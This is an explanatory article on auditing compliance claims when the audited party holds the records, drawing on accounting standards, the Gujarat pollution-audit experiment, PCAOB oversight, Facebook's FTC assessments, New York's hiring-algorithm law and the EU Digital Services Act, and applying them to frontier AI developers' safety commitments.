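# Auditing compliance claims when the audited party keeps the records, and whether it can work for frontier AI developers

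## Audits, compliance claims and who keeps the records

An audit is a systematic, independent check of whether a person or organisation has met a stated standard. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the standard and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Tax offices audit returns, public health insurers audit clinics' bills, and environmental agencies audit factories' waste water reports. Much of the evidence in these audits comes from records that the audited party, or auditee, made and still holds. Likewise, the companies that train the most capable general AI models publish safety commitments and hold most of the evidence on whether they have kept them.

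The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an audit, which the EU's railway agency reprints in ERA's *Audit*, requires that auditors not be responsible for what they audit. A companion entry, ERA's *Audit evidence*, defines evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant and verifiable. The criterion is the rule or standard against which the auditor tests a claim. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows criteria ranging from statutes to the auditee's own policies, so an auditor can hold a company to its own published promises as well as to the law.

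Accountants have defined the roles in the most detail. Their international standard for checking anything other than past financial accounts, ISAE 3000, appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Every engagement under it has at least three parties: the auditee, the auditor, and the users who rely on the auditor's report, such as investors, customers or a legislature. A regulator can fill more than one of these roles. A tax office audits taxpayers itself and relies on the result, whereas an environmental agency may write the criterion and read the report while a private firm does the checking. Either the auditee or a separate party may hire the auditor.

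ISAE 3000 also separates direct engagements, in which the auditor measures the auditee's performance, from attestation engagements, in which someone else, often the auditee, measures it and the auditor checks the result. One of its examples of attestation is compliance with law, where the company states that it complied and the auditor examines the statement.

Audits overlap with inspections, investigations and product tests, and officials often use all of them on the same company. An inspector looks at the state of a place or object on the day, such as the temperature of a restaurant's fridge at eleven in the morning. An auditor of the same restaurant would want the temperature log for the year and some evidence that it is accurate. An investigator starts from a suspicion that someone broke a particular rule and tries to establish who did what, often with legal powers to seize documents.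 An audit can begin without any suspicion, but the two can overlap. *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, allows auditors to turn to investigative staff or law enforcement for information on compliance.

A product test measures the product itself, regardless of what its maker has claimed. Crashing a car into a wall shows how the car performs in a crash, but very little about whether the manufacturer ran the test programme it described to the regulator. The AI field calls product tests evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes them from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, and uses "auditing" for the two together when outsiders carry them out with deep access to non-public information. This distinction matters because an excellent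 outside evaluation of a model can leave the developer's claims about its own conduct unchecked.

### Claims about money and claims about conduct

A payment claim is a request for money or a tax reduction that is valid only if certain facts are true. For example, a clinic that bills a public insurer for a one-hour consultation implies that the consultation took place and lasted an hour. A compliance claim is a party's statement that it met a legal duty or kept its own published commitment, as when a factory declares that its waste water stayed within the pollution limit all year.

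The clinic's auditor can use evidence from outside the clinic, which the factory's auditor may lack. The insurer has its own list of every payment, so nobody has to ask the clinic how many bills it sent, and each bill names a patient whom the auditor can call. Each false bill is also for a specific amount of money. There may be no outside record to check the factory's declaration against, and a day of illegal discharge may leave no trace except in the factory's own log. Most of frontier AI developers' statements about safety are like the factory's declaration.

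### The parts of a compliance claim

Suppose an AI company publishes this statement: "Between January and June we completed our dangerous-capability tests on every new model before any customer could use it, as section 4 of our safety framework requires." A safety framework is a company's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The claim's subject is the testing of new models that customers could use, its period is six months, and its criterion is section 4, which has to specify the tests and when the company must finish them. The supporting evidence would include a list of all models released to customers, the date each became available, and dated test results. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants standard includes similar sample statements, in which a company declares that its governance structure conformed with named criteria during a named period.

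Now suppose the company had written only that it tests its models appropriately before release. The claim would no longer specify a period or which models it covers. The word "appropriately" is the biggest problem, because two auditors with identical files could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be reliable, meaning that different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Criteria must also be relevant, complete, neutral and understandable, and vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. A criterion that is unsuitable for a thorough engagement is equally unsuitable for a light one. If only part of a claim has a usable criterion, the auditor can examine that part alone, but may need to state in the report that the rest was not examined.

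A precise criterion is not necessarily a useful one. ISAE 3000 gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both numbers can be checked, but they can lead to different conclusions, so the choice of measure, and who makes it, matters a good deal. A claim can also be so undemanding that confirming it gives users no useful information. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer stating that it thought about safety before deploying a system. They propose auditing companies against relevant outside standards, including informal best practice, as well as against the companies' own claims.

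A finding is the auditor's written conclusion that a claim is supported, unsupported or false. An unsupported claim may be true, but the evidence does not establish it. GAO has auditors develop a finding from criteria, condition, cause and effect, where relevant. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings* describes condition as the situation that actually exists. In the invented case above, the auditor might find that eight of nine models had test results from before their release, while the ninth had results from three weeks after it. That is the condition. The cause might be that the release team was working from an old checklist, and the effect that customers spent three weeks using a model whose dangers nobody had measured. The claim covered "every new model", so it is false, although the company did most of what it promised.

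### Why the auditee keeps the records

Having outsiders keep the records instead, with an observer in every clinic and beside every waste pipe, would almost always cost too much, and the auditee produces most of the records anyway in the course of its business. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an outside audit lasting from several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year.

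Another reason is expertise, because the people who know what a log entry means usually work for the company that wrote it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as leaving the design of risk management to the companies, which hold much of the technical knowledge, and having them disclose evidence that government bodies can then verify. Confidentiality is a further reason, because records may contain customers' data, trade secrets or a description of safeguards that would help someone defeat them. AI developers already withhold details of how they think a person might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

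When the auditee keeps the records, they may be inaccurate or incomplete. A record is inaccurate if its contents are false, as when a factory's log gives a reading of 25 on a day when the meter showed 40. The records are incomplete if an event that should be in the files is missing, as when the log has no entry for that day. A folder of forty genuine test results is still incomplete if it should hold forty-one. An auditor checks accuracy by starting from a record and looking for the fact behind it. To check completeness, the auditor needs independent evidence that an event took place, because reading the existing records does not reveal the missing ones.

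Both problems count as misstatements under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants standard, which defines misstatements to include omissions as well as errors, whether or not they are deliberate. The standard also lists ordinary reasons why evidence that should exist may be unavailable. The auditor may have arrived too late, the company's retention policy may have allowed staff to delete the file, its information systems may be inadequate, or the company may have restricted access. A gap is therefore weak evidence of concealment until the auditor knows which of these caused it.

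ISAE 3000's advice on access shows how far an auditor depends on the auditee's cooperation. Before accepting the work, the auditor may ask the auditee to agree to provide all the relevant information it knows of, any further information on request, and unrestricted access to staff. Even if the auditee agrees, it initially decides what is relevant, and the auditor can request a further document only after learning or guessing that it exists.

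### How much confidence an audit gives

The accounting profession defines two levels of assurance in terms of engagement risk, the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion about a claim that is materially wrong. The auditor has no influence over how prone the claim is to error (inherent risk) or whether the auditee's own checks fail to catch an error (control risk), but does influence the chance that the audit's procedures will miss it (detection risk).

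For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce engagement risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, for example that the company complied with section 4 in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that, based on the work done, nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A hurried reader can easily mistake the two conclusions for the same thing.

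A reasonable assurance engagement requires more work than a limited one. In a limited engagement, the auditor considers how the auditee prepared its claim and concentrates on the areas where errors are likely. In a reasonable engagement, the auditor must study the auditee's relevant internal controls, which are its arrangements for preventing and catching errors in the claim. The auditor must also confirm that these controls exist by doing more than asking the responsible staff, and must test whether they operated effectively if it intends to rely on them or cannot get enough evidence any other way.

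Limited assurance ranges from raising users' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable assurance, which is why the auditor's report has to summarise the procedures. Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, since auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants standard, failure to obtain enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not an acceptable reason for switching to a limited engagement. This rule is important when the auditee holds the records, because without it an auditee could get a less demanding audit by supplying less evidence. Brundage and colleagues have adapted the profession's terms into a four-level scale for AI companies, the AI Assurance Levels, whose lower levels are better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

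### Following a procedure and getting the result

Procedural compliance means carrying out the steps a rule prescribes, while substantive compliance means achieving the result those steps are meant to produce. A school has the first without the second if it holds and logs a fire drill every term but still needs ten minutes to empty the building. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI companies. In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether the company adheres to its safety framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to mitigate the risks.

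The accountants' test of whether a control operated effectively can show that a release check worked as intended throughout the audit period, but the check may have been designed to address the wrong danger.

How much an audit reveals about results depends on whether its criterion specifies a result or a procedure. A pollution limit specifies a result, so an auditor who establishes that a factory stayed within it has learned something about the pollution reaching the river. If a company commits to running a certain test before release, it can comply fully even if the test is too weak to find anything.

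### What frontier developers publish and what they keep

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Several laws set the boundary by the amount of computation used in training, but Brundage and colleagues prefer to set it by capability and include general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. These companies publish safety frameworks, and they commonly release a new model with a model report, also called a system card or model card, that describes its properties and risks. Most of the material an outsider could use to check either document stays inside the company. The table groups the main kinds of record from a longer inventory by Brundage and colleagues and pairs each with a claim an auditor might use it to test.

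| Kind of record | Typical contents | Example of a claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Training runs, allocation of computing power, hardware configuration | The company disclosed every training run above a stated size |
| Test results | Scores from internal and outside evaluations, with the prompts, scoring rules and logs of model outputs | The company tested every model before release and reported the results fairly |
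| Incident files | Internal incident reports, staff messages about safety-relevant events, complaints from users | The company reported every serious incident |
| Deployment decisions | Approval emails, escalation threads, decision logs, board minutes | The responsible managers saw the test results before they approved each release |
| System logs | Events and changes in the systems that customers use | The safeguards in the model report were running throughout the period |

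Most of these claims depend on completeness. A single undisclosed training run or unreported incident makes such a claim false even if every document the auditor has is genuine. Brundage and colleagues regard the core difficulty for high-assurance audits as confirming that the company has revealed all the relevant systems, training runs and governance processes, which they call the completeness problem.

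Such gaps can also arise without concealment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reviews research on AI development in general and reports incomplete documentation and a lack of effective system logging. Developers often work on several projects at once, and the field tends to treat documentation as time-consuming and optional. Few rules specify which records AI companies must create and maintain, unlike in heavily regulated fields such as health care. An auditor who asks for the results of a particular test may therefore learn that the company ran the test but made no record of it.

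## Appointing and paying the auditor

An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with whoever awards it. A government body can avoid this by auditing with its own staff. Otherwise, a private firm does the audit, and either the auditee or a third party, usually a regulator, chooses and pays the firm.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine settings, from aircraft certification to the EU's audits of large online platforms. It rates auditors on independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. A government auditor does well on independence, because it has no client to lose and the public can hold it to account. It can also have security-cleared staff and legal powers to demand evidence. But its budget is inflexible, and it tends to build expertise only where the public worries about the risk. As a rough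 first approximation, Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body for advanced AI might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US.

A private firm that the auditee selects can hire specialists quickly and move them between clients, at no cost to the taxpayer. Its independence is weak, however, because leniency helps it win the next contract. If a public body appoints the firm instead, the firm can still supply specialists, but it has to satisfy that body to be reappointed. Public tendering is slow, though, and the firm may still have a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting to the companies it audits.

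Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They would leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. A developer's claim that it followed its own safety framework mainly concerns governance, so under this division a private firm would probably check it. Their case studies describe which arrangements industries use but don't measure which ones work best. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment on factories in India.

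### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and send the readings to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

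Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded that auditors often skipped some of the readings. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose half of a provisional list of 633 plants for a new audit system, then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. This left 233 treatment plants and 240 control plants, most of them textile factories. The control plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the treatment plants, the system changed in four ways:

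- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
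- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored an auditor's accuracy on each pollutant by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If an auditor reported 120, the back-check found 150 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −0.3. They averaged the scores for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks would score zero.

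Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know this could happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, compared with about 56% in the back-checks. This difference of 29 percentage points is the study's measure of false reports of compliance.

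The new system cut that difference by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since treatment auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked for both groups at once, and they reported higher pollution at treatment plants than at control plants. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result, because the same firms reported more honestly under different incentives.

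About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers surveyed both groups and found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

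The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits changed what plants did mainly where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

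### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the treatment group received random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no matching jump at control plants, which is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

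Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. Without back-checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or kick some of it back to the plant. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A government that adopted only central payment could not cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence that central payment alone would work.

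The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures are far from definitive. They measured results for only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The regulator approved the changes and had people on the study team. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists this involvement among the reasons the findings proved useful.

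Back-checks work well for pollution because an engineer can measure the same outlet again ten days later. An outside team could likewise re-run many of an AI developer's capability tests. But re-running them would not show whether the developer had finished its own tests by the day of a release. To check that claim, the team would have to examine dated records rather than the model.

### Inspecting the auditors

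US companies still pay their own financial auditors, but a public body now oversees those auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose accounts were false. The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and sets standards for them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Three former heads of the SEC argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the final law did not require this.

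National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* describes two parts of an audit firm's inspection. Inspectors study the whole firm, including its leadership, independence, training, choice of clients and the way it pays its partners. They also examine the files of particular audits, about 50 to 60 a year at each of the four largest firms. They favor riskier audits, such as those of companies that have just made complicated acquisitions, so the rate of bad audits in an inspection report is not an estimate for all of a firm's work. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that inspectors found significant deficiencies in six of the 64 PwC audits they reviewed in 2025.

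The law requires the PCAOB to report publicly on every inspection, and it publishes more than 150 reports a year. It initially withholds some criticisms of a firm's quality control and publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them satisfactorily within 12 months, as it did for two reports on 1 September (PCAOB, 2026). It can also impose fines, which came to $17.6 million in its 2025 auditing cases, half the 2024 total but above the average for the previous five years, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

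The colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again, whereas PCAOB inspectors mostly review the auditor's work. They can see that an auditor skipped a test or accepted weak evidence, but a review of the audit file may not reveal that the company gave the auditor convincing false records.

In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new board members, leaving one existing member in place. Logothetis spent forty years at EY, one of the four largest audit firms, before retiring in 2019 (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). The chairman's salary fell by 52% and the other members' by 42% (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*).

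Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' own quality control systems. Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, calls the standard QC 1000 the foundation of this plan. QC 1000 requires firms to design quality control procedures and report on them to the PCAOB every year. The SEC approved amendments to the standard on 2 November 2026, and the standard takes effect on 15 December, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

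CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the SEC or the PCAOB's new board is trying to dilute the findings against the largest firms. The published results cannot answer this, because a lower deficiency rate could mean better audits or gentler inspections. Relying more on quality control systems also carries a risk, because the audit firms would then be making claims about their own conduct and keeping many of the records behind those claims, as their clients do.

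For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. The changes of 2026 suggest that how strict such a body is would depend heavily on who appoints its board and controls its budget.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. Its order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

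The order described the programme in general terms, and Facebook specified the controls. PwC then assessed whether those controls were suitable and working, starting from a written assertion by Facebook's management. This gave Facebook a lot of influence over the scope of the assessment. PwC also had to trust Facebook to disclose problems that the listed controls did not reveal.

PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. In December 2015, Facebook had learned from a newspaper that the developer of a quiz app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later said that this could have affected up to 87 million people. The assessment would have reassured its readers, but the FTC later alleged that Facebook was breaking the order.

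In 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a new FTC order. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and must not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. Facebook still pays the assessor, so the FTC addressed the conflict of interest mainly by changing what evidence the assessor must collect and who can dismiss the assessor.

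### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen or rank people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

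The city requires the auditor only to compare how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and racial groups. The auditor does not have to examine age or disability, or check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. The auditor calculates these rates from employers' data on past applicants, or from test data if there is too little. An auditor who does not investigate further is trusting that this data is accurate and complete.

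Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist" a decision, which the city defines as cases where the tool's output is the only factor, the most important factor, or able to override the others. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. An employer that decides it does not can publish nothing.

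For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tools. The others may have been breaking the law, using no such tools, or using tools that they considered exempt. The investigators could not tell which, and the study's term for this is "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed ratios between groups above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences in hiring. That could mean the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results decided the law did not cover them.

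The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", partly because compliance reviews were inaccurate. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that the department received only two complaints in two years, and that when the Comptroller's team made 12 test calls about the law to the city's helpline, staff directed only three correctly.

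Complaints are a poor way to find missing audits, because applicants who don't know that an algorithm rejected them have no reason to complain. According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Nobody had a list of the tools in use, so the department could check the audits it found but could not tell how many were missing.

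### Large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor, but the Act forbids fees that depend on the result, restricts the auditor's other work for the company, and limits the auditor to ten consecutive years.

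A platform cannot narrow the scope as easily as Facebook could, because the Act requires an audit of all its main duties, including the assessment of risks to society. The auditor has to reach reasonable assurance and label its conclusion on each duty positive, positive with comments or negative. But many of the duties have no obvious measure. A platform must take "reasonable" and "effective" steps against the risks it identifies. The EU's detailed audit rules require it to tell the auditor what internal controls it has and what benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject those benchmarks, but may have little else to use. The auditor also depends on the platform's staff and internal data to find out how the recommendation and moderation systems work.

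Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024 and a second round in late 2025. Some conclusions were negative, so auditors do sometimes give bad news to the companies that pay them. It is harder to say what they missed. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. That case came from the Commission's own investigation, since it had announced preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, before the first audit reports. Nobody has re-examined a random sample of the audits' positive conclusions, so Europe has no estimate of false compliance to compare with the 29 points in Gujarat.

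### The case for auditee-paid audits

One argument for letting AI developers hire their own auditors is speed. A developer can sign a contract before a release, while a public body may still be writing its tender. Another is that few people can assess frontier models, and private firms can pay to recruit them. Brundage and colleagues favour a private auditing industry partly because it would not rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. An auditor that returns each year also gets to know a company's systems, and one with a valuable reputation risks damaging it by approving a false claim.

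The argument from skill supports using private auditors, but not letting the auditee choose them. In Gujarat the same private firms did better work when the plants could neither select nor pay them. A developer could also bear the cost of an audit without controlling the payment, for example through a compulsory fee to a central fund. Duflo and colleagues accept that familiarity with the auditee matters in complicated fields such as financial auditing, where they suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They give less weight to auditors' reputation, because US financial history suggests that it does not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight, even where a few large firms dominate.

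Speed is the better argument for letting developers choose their own auditors, but a regulator could also save time by approving auditors in advance and assigning them for several years. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, enough to make random assignment meaningful. Random assignment would achieve little if only three firms could audit a frontier developer and two of them also worked for it as consultants. The regulator could still set rules on auditors' other work for developers.

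Changing who pays would not have fixed everything in the technology cases. A randomly assigned auditor in New York would still have run the same narrow calculations, and only on the tools that employers had disclosed. At Facebook, having someone else pay the assessor would have helped only if the assessor had also looked beyond the controls on Facebook's list. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers currently give outside assessors access through individual contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor. Those terms would also need to let the auditor add models and records to the scope after the work has begun.

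## Testing records that the audited party has made

An auditor with access to a company's records still has to find out whether they are complete and accurate. Auditors usually learn how the company produces its records, test whether any are missing and whether the existing ones are true, look for evidence from outside the company, and then resolve any discrepancies. They often have to return to an earlier step, because an odd test result raises new questions about how staff made the record.

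The AI company in the earlier example claims that between January and June it completed its dangerous-capability tests on every new model before any customer could use it. The auditor receives a spreadsheet of dated test results.

### How the company makes its records

US government auditors usually start by interviewing people who know the data system, reading its documentation and running some basic tests, according to GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019). They ask whether a machine generates the entries or a person types them, whether staff choose from fixed options or write free text, and whether anyone checks the entries. If an AI company's testing software logs a score and a time as soon as a test ends, a false date means that someone altered the log or the clock. But if an engineer fills in a spreadsheet every Friday, the engineer may just have misremembered the date.

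An auditor can establish little from interviews. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on evidence in financial audits, does not let an auditor rely on staff's answers alone when testing a control, and neither does ISAE 3000. Watching staff work is better evidence, but it covers only the time the auditor was watching, and people may work differently with an auditor in the room.

Under the government standards that GAO reprints, auditors assume neither that management is dishonest nor that its honesty is unquestioned, and they may accept documents as genuine unless they have a reason for doubt. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document is false or that someone has secretly changed its terms. This approach keeps audits affordable, since few documents are forgeries, but a forgery that raises no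 suspicion will often go undetected.

AS 1105 requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. This rule would cover the AI company's spreadsheet if the standard applied to safety claims. The information must also be precise enough for the purpose. For example, a log that gives only the month of each test cannot show that a test finished before a release on the 14th of that month.

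Testing the controls can save the auditor a lot of work. If only the testing software can write to the log and nobody can edit entries afterwards, the auditor may need to check fewer of them. But the company designed those controls, and a senior manager may be able to bypass them. Auditors also neglect this kind of testing fairly often. In their 2021 and 2022 inspections, PCAOB inspectors linked 17% of the deficiencies they identified to insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of company information and other data, or of the controls over it.

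### Tracing in both directions

An auditor can find some gaps by examining the file itself. GAO suggests comparing the number of records with the organisation's own totals, and looking for empty fields, duplicates, invalid identifiers and dates in an impossible order. At the AI company, the auditor might find a test that finished before it started, or a test of a model that did not yet exist. If the software numbers its test runs and the file goes from 411 to 413, the auditor can ask for run 412.

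These checks take little effort and catch many careless mistakes. They are less useful against someone who wants to hide a run, because that person can renumber the remaining runs and change the total to match.

GAO also has auditors trace from a database to its source documents or from the documents to the database, depending on what concerns them. The same idea applies to records and events generally.

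| Direction | What the auditor does | What it can reveal | Example at the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| From record to event | Picks an entry and looks for proof that the event happened as described | False or inaccurate entries | Takes a test result from the spreadsheet and looks for the raw model outputs and the time of the run |
| From event to record | Picks an event known from another source and looks for its entry | Missing entries | Takes a model that customers could use in March and looks for its test result in the spreadsheet |

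If a company released nine models but has genuine test results for only eight, an auditor who traces those results back to their tests will find no errors. Under AS 1105, the direction of testing affects whether evidence is relevant, because relevance depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement.

Which direction matters more depends on the claim. A clinic can make more money by billing for consultations that never took place, so its auditor will mostly trace from bills to patients. An AI company that claims to have reported every serious incident would benefit from leaving incidents out, so its auditor should spend more time tracing from incidents to reports. This is harder because someone has to know about an incident before the auditor can look for its report.

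For model releases, the starting points are easy to find because customers have invoices and the company announces new models publicly. A model that only employees use, or an abandoned training run, may leave no outside trace that the auditor can easily get.

Tracing a record back to the event can also fail because no source document exists. GAO notes that there may never have been one if staff entered data directly into a system. Many software logs also lack source documents, because the log entry is the original record of the event. The auditor then has to rely more on other data tests and on controls, including technical controls that make later changes to a log detectable.

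### What a random sample can miss

Auditors rarely check every record. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 incident files, and in 50 of them staff described a serious incident as minor. The auditor picks 59 files at random and would recognise any of those 50 on reading it.

The chance that the first file is good is 950 out of 1,000. If it is, 949 good files remain among 999, and so on for 59 files. Multiplying these gives the chance that the sample misses every bad file:

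(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (892/942) ≈ 0.044, or about 4%

A quicker approximation is 0.95 to the power of 59, which is 4.8%. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of files for which this approximation falls below 5%, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong in 59 files can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the files on the list are bad.

Now suppose the company removes 40 of the bad files before it gives the auditor the list. The list has 960 files, of which 10 are bad, and the calculation becomes:

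(950/960) × (949/959) × … × (892/902) ≈ 0.53, or about 53%

The auditor does the same work but is now more likely than not to find nothing. To bring the chance of a miss back down to about 4%, the auditor would have to read roughly 256 files, and could still find at most the ten bad files that remain. If the company had removed all 50 bad files, the auditor could read every file on the list without finding a problem.

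About 1% of the 960 files are bad, so the auditor who reports that fewer than 5% are bad is right about the list. But the list is incomplete, and a random sample represents only the files that could have been selected, so the finding does not cover all of the company's incidents.

An independent list of incidents would help much more than a bigger sample. Suppose the auditor got a list of all 1,000 incidents from another source, such as customers' complaints, and looked for 59 of them, chosen at random, in the company's files. The chance of picking none of the 40 incidents whose files were removed would be about 8%. Even an independent count, without details of the incidents, would show that 960 files were too few. Neither check would work if the company also controlled the source of the list or count.

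Auditors can also choose records because they look suspicious or important. This is often a better way to find problems, but under AS 1105 auditors may not project the results onto the records they did not examine. That restriction also matters when a regulator wants to estimate a sum owed. If the records listed nine model releases, the auditor could examine all nine instead of sampling, but would still need to find out whether any release was missing from the records.

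### How auditors rank evidence

Evidence from outside the company can help with both accuracy and completeness, but some of it is better than the rest. AS 1105 gives general rules for judging reliability:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that reaches the auditor indirectly.
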